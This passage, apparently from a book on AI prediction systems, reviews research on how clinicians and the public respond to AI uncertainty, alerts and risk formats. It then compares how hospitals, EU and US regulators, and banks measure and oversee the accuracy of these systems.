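People react to an AI's stated confidence, but often unhelpfully. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but an explanation of its uncertainty did not change their confidence. *Referential Uncertainty* reports that hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people more sceptical of both right and wrong answers, so they accepted less of an AI's advice but were no more accurate.

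Practice can help. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, paid 200 people online to judge, 50 times each, whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a cloud of dots. The AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue, and participants found out after every answer whether they were right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers model the learning with a line like the one that analysts use for calibration:

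log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated a stated confidence of 20% as if it were 41%. With experience, they adjusted both numbers. But when the researchers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

A nurse would find this much harder than the participants did, because patients' outcomes can arrive late or never.

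### When the system declines to predict

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Software that withholds doubtful predictions would address this complaint. The usual argument for such software assumes that when a prediction is withheld, people decide as well as they would have without any AI.

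Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with breathing failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. One group saw all of the software's predictions. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the software's prediction was wrong, apart from a few right predictions that the researchers withheld to make the test realistic:

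| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, although they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

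The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by looking up the true diagnoses. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would probably do worse. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a hospital ward, where a missed treatment can harm a patient.

### Alert fatigue

A prediction shown as an alert can fail because staff have stopped reading alerts. This loss of attention, called alert fatigue, comes from too many alerts, especially false or trivial ones. The usual evidence for it is the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss without following the recommendation. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research on drug-interaction warnings in which the override rate ranged from 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%.

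A high override rate can also be sensible. If only 4% of embolism alerts are right, which is below the 10% threshold for a scan, staff who know nothing else about the patients should override every alert.

The reasons for overriding matter too. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (about 60%) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. But in 650 of those cases, they chose a reason such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient, though this doesn't show whether they later did so.

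Staff seem to pay less attention to alerts when they receive more of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes British research in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses with fewer than ten. The alerts may not have been the cause, since busier wards may have both more alerts and more tired nurses. At one large hospital, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the hospital redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%, staff accepted them more readily. Most of this evidence concerns alerts based on fixed rules about drugs, not AI predictions.

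### One risk in six forms

Suppose a patient's chance of an embolism is 20%, and the range of plausible values is 12% to 31%. A hospital could tell the patient in any of these ways:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 20% of patients with results like yours have a clot in their lungs. |
| Frequency | Of 100 patients with results like yours, 20 have a clot in their lungs and 80 don't. |
| 1 in X | 1 in 5 patients with results like yours has a clot in their lungs. |
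| Words | You could have a clot in your lungs, but it is unlikely. |
| Range | Between 12% and 31% of patients with results like yours have a clot in their lungs. Our best estimate is 20%. |
| Refusal | The system can't give a reliable estimate for you. You may or may not have a clot, so a doctor needs to check. |

The phrase "patients with results like yours" specifies the group, because a patient told only "20% chance" can't know which group the 20% is taken from. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends naming the group and, for future events, the time period.

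The first three forms are mathematically the same, but people perceive them differently. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that percentages made the risk of dying from the disease seem lowest and "1 in X" made it seem highest. People also agreed most about how large a risk was when they saw a percentage. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025), which drew on 316 papers, found strong evidence against using "1 in X" or words alone. It found strong evidence for icon arrays, which in this case would be a picture of 100 people with 20 coloured in.

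Describing risk in words can mislead people because they attach different numbers to the same words. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials and found that common verbal descriptions led people to overestimate the risk of side effects.

Most of the many studies behind these findings examined what patients and the public perceive. Ancker, Benda and colleagues conclude in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that the evidence about perceptions is far stronger than the evidence about what people then do. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues also say that ways of communicating uncertainty, such as a range, need more research.

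A range doesn't always help with the decision. If 20% is the average of the plausible values, the expected loss from scanning or not scanning this patient is the same as if the risk were exactly 20%, because both losses change in proportion to the probability. The range is useful when staff can narrow it before deciding, for instance with a blood test.

### Does openness build trust?

Telling people about uncertainty does little damage to trust, at least for official statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people COVID-19 figures with or without a numerical range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the figure, but it did not affect trust in the source. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), both numerical and verbal statements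 of uncertainty made figures seem less certain, but trust fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was in words. That research included a preregistered replication, so the finding is fairly secure. It supports openness about uncertainty, but it doesn't show that openness builds trust, which is what Marwala expects.

The evidence on AI predictions is thinner and mixed. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked the outlines that software had drawn around diseased tissue. When the software also showed its uncertainty, they worked faster and rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when it didn't. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reviews a telehealth experiment on sore throats in which trust was lower for an AI tool that displayed its performance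 figures than for a familiar clinical score (4.65 against 4.95). Familiarity could explain that difference. The AI's advice in the experiment was always right, so participants were wrong to trust it less.

People should trust a prediction system more only when it deserves more trust. If a hospital had published the poor Michigan results for Epic's first sepsis model, trust in the model should have fallen. An experiment on warranted trust therefore has to test whether people rely more on good predictions than on bad ones. Neither the tuberculosis study's trust ratings nor a survey of how much the public trusts AI can show this.

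People's reported trust can also differ from what they do. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

A system's observed accuracy seems to affect people more than its stated confidence does. *Referential Uncertainty* describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which observed accuracy had the stronger effect on whether people accepted advice. But people can overreact to the errors they see. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that trust sometimes collapsed after users saw errors, even when the system was performing as well as expected. If a system is right 90% of the time, someone who stops using it after its first mistake loses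 advice that is usually correct.

Telling users in advance what to expect might prevent this, but the evidence so far isn't promising. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* compared introductory tutorials for software that finds lung nodules. Across 140 assessments, neither the type of tutorial nor the type of information the software displayed had a significant effect on the radiologists' conclusions.

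## Who has to measure the risk, and who checks?

Measuring prediction risk is hard to organise because each party usually holds only part of the information. The developer has the model and often the training data, but seldom learns what happened to patients scored after the sale. The hospital has the outcomes, with the gaps and delays described earlier, but may be unable to inspect or rebuild the software. Outside researchers often have neither the model nor the outcomes, and patients may not know that a system scored them.

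The two best-known independent tests of prediction systems were voluntary. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's first sepsis model on the university's own patients, and Amsterdam let journalists test Smart Check.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls the lack of clear duties in clinical AI an "accountability vacuum" and separates four kinds of responsibility that people tend to merge. Suppose the software at Elim Hospital misses Tinyiko's clot. Legal liability determines who pays compensation, and professional accountability concerns whether the nurse acted properly. Institutional governance concerns whether the hospital should have tested the software before relying on it, and regulatory oversight concerns whether the product should be on sale. A country can have rules for all four and still give nobody the job of checking whether the software misses more clots this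 year than last.

### What measurement needs from an organisation

Calculating an error rate requires access to both scores and outcomes. The hospital needs a record of every score, with its time and the software version that produced it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) recommends settling data access, software versions, updates and responsibility for adverse events at purchase. The hospital has less bargaining power later, because changing suppliers is expensive.

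Someone also has to be responsible for measuring the risk. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) warns that without organised oversight, responsibility spreads across departments and users' complaints may never reach anyone who can change the system. For example, when lactate results start arriving an hour late, the laboratory knows about the new schedule, the data team sees more missing values and the ward sees fewer alerts. Unless one person is responsible for connecting these facts, each department may assume that another is dealing with the problem.

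The owner needs paid time and staff. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed prediction models in live clinical use and found that the successful projects had invested heavily in design, training and monitoring. Money also determines whether anyone can act on a correct prediction. Duke University's hospitals used a model to find patients likely to be readmitted, but staff could offer extra help to only about a quarter of those it flagged.

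A prediction system should have a stopping rule before launch, including a fallback that staff can use the same day. For example, a hospital could decide to switch off its embolism software if the share of missed clots is clearly above 25%, and have radiologists read scans in order of arrival instead. Without such a rule, the people who championed the system may end up deciding whether its results are bad enough to stop it, while it keeps running.

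Hospitals have to report failures externally because one hospital may see too few to recognise a pattern. If ten hospitals each have three missed clots in patients with the same kind of implant, each may attribute its three to chance. Thirty similar cases would give the developer a reason to investigate, but only if all ten hospitals report them.

People need to know that a system scored them and have a way to challenge the result. Equifax's customers could not have guessed that test code had lowered their credit scores. When an appeal succeeds, the organisation also learns of a confirmed error. But appeals are a poor way to estimate the error rate, because many people with a good case never appeal.

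### How many organisations check

In a 2025 Health Affairs paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that sold them their electronic records system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. So only about 40% of all the hospitals both used a model and had tested its accuracy locally.

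Federal figures for 2024 are more encouraging. About 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and roughly four in five of those hospitals said they evaluated its accuracy and monitored it after launch. However, these figures are self-reported, and "monitored" could mean anything from a monthly comparison with confirmed diagnoses to an occasional look at the supplier's dashboard.

Amusa and colleagues found that few papers on models in live use described ongoing monitoring, and only a handful compared performance between groups of patients. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, though it doesn't name the review. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

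None of the 12 studies reported formal oversight, which is worrying because hospitals that publish their work are probably among the more careful ones. But Yesil goes too far in concluding that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", since a paper about a launch may not describe what the hospital did afterwards. One counterexample is Duke's sepsis program, Sepsis Watch, which according to Amusa and colleagues had its own system for monitoring and feedback, and rapid response nurses who followed the predictions on a dashboard.

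Guidance for developers has a similar gap. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for building and evaluating software that supports clinical decisions. Nine made no recommendations about involving health professionals, and none suggested involving them in monitoring after the product is on the market, for example by asking nurses whether its alerts had become less useful.

In the Health Affairs survey, hospitals with high profit margins and those belonging to larger health systems were more likely to test their models. In the 2024 figures, more than 80% of hospitals in such systems used predictive AI, compared with fewer than 40% of independent ones. Most of the projects that Amusa and colleagues reviewed were at large academic hospitals in rich countries.

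The evidence that comes with a product can't make up for missing local tests. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and three had evidence on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. It would be unreasonable to demand a mortality trial for devices that only sharpen images, but those devices can't explain a figure as low as three.

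Lunde adds that companies often use FDA clearance to help them enter markets in other countries. A hospital in a poor country may therefore buy a system that nobody has tested on patients like its own, and it may also have the fewest people available to test it.

### Four ways to divide the work

Laws and official guidance differ on which organisation measures the risk. The table compares the EU's AI Act, the FDA's rules for medical devices, a US rule on the software behind electronic health records, and US guidance for banks.

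| Rules | Who measures | What is disclosed | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The developer before and after sale; the organisation using the system monitors its operation | Accuracy figures for the buyer, and notice to people affected by decisions | Suspension of use, a report to the authorities, possible fines |
| FDA device rules | The manufacturer | Usually a public summary of the evidence for authorisation | Reports of serious harm, then correction or recall |
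| US health records rule (2024) | The supplier | Facts about the tool for hospitals | Possible loss of certification for failing to disclose |
| US bank guidance (2011) | Staff within the bank who are independent of the model's builders | Reports for the bank's board and supervisors, with little for the public | Limits on the model's use, and action by supervisors |

None of them sets a minimum accuracy for all prediction systems.

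### The European Union's postponed duties

The AI Act became law in 2024 and has the broadest requirements of the four, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to National Law Review, these systems include stand-alone software for uses such as credit, employment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 15 requires the developer of a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state in the instructions what that level is and how it was measured. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. After sale, Article 72 requires the developer to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*.

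The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for hospitals, banks and public agencies that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the developer and the authorities and stop using it. They must also tell people when a stand-alone high-risk system helps to make a decision about them.

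The developer must evaluate performance over time, but the hospital has the outcomes. Article 72 refers only to data that users "may" provide, and Article 26 requires users to inform developers "where relevant", which doesn't clearly oblige a hospital to send confirmed diagnoses every month. If the contract doesn't require this either, the developer could meet its duty with a monitoring plan that relies mainly on complaints.

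In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties. Articles 14, 15 and 26 will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Article 72's status is less clear because the amendment did not postpone that part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats monitoring as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the rules that define which of these products are high-risk don't apply until August 2028, so it is hard to say which products the duty covers now.

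The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the Dutch probation service brings OxRec back before December 2027, and OxRec counts as an AI system (which the service disputes), the service could have until 2030 to meet the requirements.

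The exemption could also encourage companies to leave old systems alone, because redesigning a declining model may bring it under the Act. An unchanged design doesn't show that a system is still safe, since all four of Kopanitsa's clinical systems lost calibration while nobody changed them.

The same regulation makes it easier to measure bias. A hospital can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity, which European privacy law protects as sensitive data. Organisations may now process such data to find and correct bias if no other data will do, they restrict access to it, and they delete it afterwards. Organisations that merely use a high-risk system may do this but don't have to.

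Checking compliance requires technical standards and working authorities, and both are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. National authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that a country can start enforcement only once it has set up its authority. Standard Intelligence puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each country decides how far fines apply to its public bodies.

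### American rules for devices, records and banks

The FDA checks a manufacturer's evidence before a device goes on sale. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally needs another review, which makes frequent retraining slow and expensive. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can instead ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan has to describe:

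1. the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
2. how it will develop, test and release them
3. their likely benefits and risks, and how it will control the risks

For example, the manufacturer of an embolism detector could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if sensitivity on an agreed set of test scans stays above 85%. The manufacturer can then make that change without another review. This avoids having to either leave a model to decline or let its manufacturer alter it freely, but the protection depends on the quality of the test in the plan. If the test scans are five years old, the new version could pass and still do badly on current patients.

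*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) notes that FDA policy increasingly emphasises monitoring after launch. The general legal duty has been narrower, requiring manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that their devices may have caused or contributed to. This works when a pump stops, but when software misses a clot, the error can look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Software may therefore get worse without generating any reports, and the FDA can't order a recall over a danger it doesn't know about.

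Some software that hospitals use to support decisions falls outside the FDA's authority. A 2024 federal rule on certified health record software was meant to make such tools easier to judge. From January 2025, a supplier that included its own predictive tool in this software had to let hospitals see 31 facts about the tool, such as its intended use, its training data and any results from external validation, but the supplier did not have to meet a particular standard. Only hospitals with staff who could interpret this information could use it to reject a poor tool, and patients did not receive it automatically.

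In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements to reduce the burden on suppliers. Hospitals can protect themselves by writing the same requirements into their contracts, though this will be easier for a large health system than for a rural clinic.

Bank supervisors have worked on this problem the longest. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on testing models in 2000. In 2011, it and the Federal Reserve issued a fuller version, known as SR 11-7. The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of their models, examine each model's design and data, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with results. The guidance applied to models that banks bought as well as those they built.

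Piorkowski and colleagues wrote in 2022 that banks have an independent internal group assess each model, and that this group's work feeds into periodic external audits. An internal group can see the data and the code, which outsiders often can't. Piorkowski and colleagues warn that internal assessments in general can suffer from conflicts of interest, while external ones cost more and may expose trade secrets. Banks use both, but a hospital with two data analysts would struggle to do the same.

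Banks also have a financial motive to check their predictions, because a bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money. Hospitals lack this motive, since a hospital with a poor sepsis model may never have to pay for the cases it missed. But the motive only leads banks to look for bad loans, because they never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid. American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. This helps an applicant correct a false record, but not discover that the whole model is out of date.

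### Should measurement be compulsory?

Marwala wants regulators to require measurement wherever the stakes are high. The best argument for this is that voluntary measurement may be rarest where people need it most, because the organisations able to measure often have reasons not to. A developer that discovers a weakness may lose sales, and a hospital that publishes a poor result looks worse than one that never tested its software. The harm falls mainly on patients, applicants and defendants, who can't order a test.

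It also takes a lot of clinicians' time, and part of the work is the same for every hospital, whatever its size. If a clinician needs 15 minutes to decide whether each patient really had the condition, labelling the 738 cases from the earlier example takes about 185 hours. That is 11 seconds per admission at a hospital with 60,000 admissions a year, and five and a half minutes at one with 2,000. Elim Hospital has no doctor available even for Tinyiko, so nobody there could do this work.

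An unfunded requirement could lead small hospitals to give up useful software or file reports that nobody has properly checked. A regional team could do the analysis for many small hospitals, and the developer could pay for it as part of the purchase price. Each hospital would still need some of its own cases in the sample, because performance differs so much between hospitals.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only postpones the problem. According to the amendment, the burden is heavier than expected because standards are missing and national authorities are being set up slowly. Some of the cost that companies complain about therefore comes from preparing for rules whose details aren't settled, and it should fall once they are.

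New York City's law on hiring software shows how a duty to measure can become a formality. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor compare how often the software selects people from different groups, and must publish the results. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that the law sets no passing threshold and doesn't specify the auditors' qualifications. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the auditor reports a ratio of 0.75. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to a perfect 1, although it would be useless for finding good employees.

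Many employers published no audit. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that they had searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits. Some of the employers may not have used software that the law covers, but outsiders couldn't tell, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. Enforcement was also weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible for enforcing the law had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

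Checklists carry a similar danger. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) presents one for British hospitals, based on problems staff met in projects such as introducing software that finds fractures. That is a sensible way to choose the questions. Other projects at the same hospital trust have used the checklist, but the paper doesn't present this early use as independent validation. A regulator that made the checklist compulsory therefore couldn't assume that completing it prevents harm.

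There is also a good case for leaving the choice of method open. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 measures of fairness alone, and a law that required one could lead developers to improve that measure while making the others worse. They compare AI with refrigerators, for which American law sets a maximum energy consumption. AI is harder to regulate because a sepsis model can work well in one hospital and poorly in another, while a refrigerator uses roughly the same electricity in most kitchens.

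The European Union has moved towards giving developers more choice in how they monitor their systems. The original Act called for a compulsory template for monitoring plans. The amendment replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, so that developers can fit their plans to their own organisations.

But developers with too much freedom to choose their method can pick the one that gives the most flattering figure. Epic's newer sepsis model, for example, looked much better with one score per patient than when Tuttle and colleagues checked it hour by hour. A company could publish only the better figure, which would mislead a buyer comparing it with a competitor's hourly figure.

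Regulators could avoid much of this by prescribing what organisations report and letting them choose how to build systems and estimate uncertainty, whether with Bayesian methods, an ensemble or something else. Each report would name the population, the dates, the label and the moment of prediction. It would also give the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each large group of patients, at the threshold staff use. Anyone could then calculate sensitivity, PPV or a preferred measure of fairness from these counts. Where a system shows probabilities, the report would also cover their calibration.

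Automatic penalties for bad figures would be risky. A rule that suspended any system whose PPV fell by a fifth would have stopped the veterans' risk score, even though its PPV fell mainly because the base rate fell. For most systems, a poor result should first lead to an investigation by someone who neither built nor bought the system, with a deadline. Immediate suspension makes more sense when a wrong prediction can kill or imprison someone and staff can work safely without the software.
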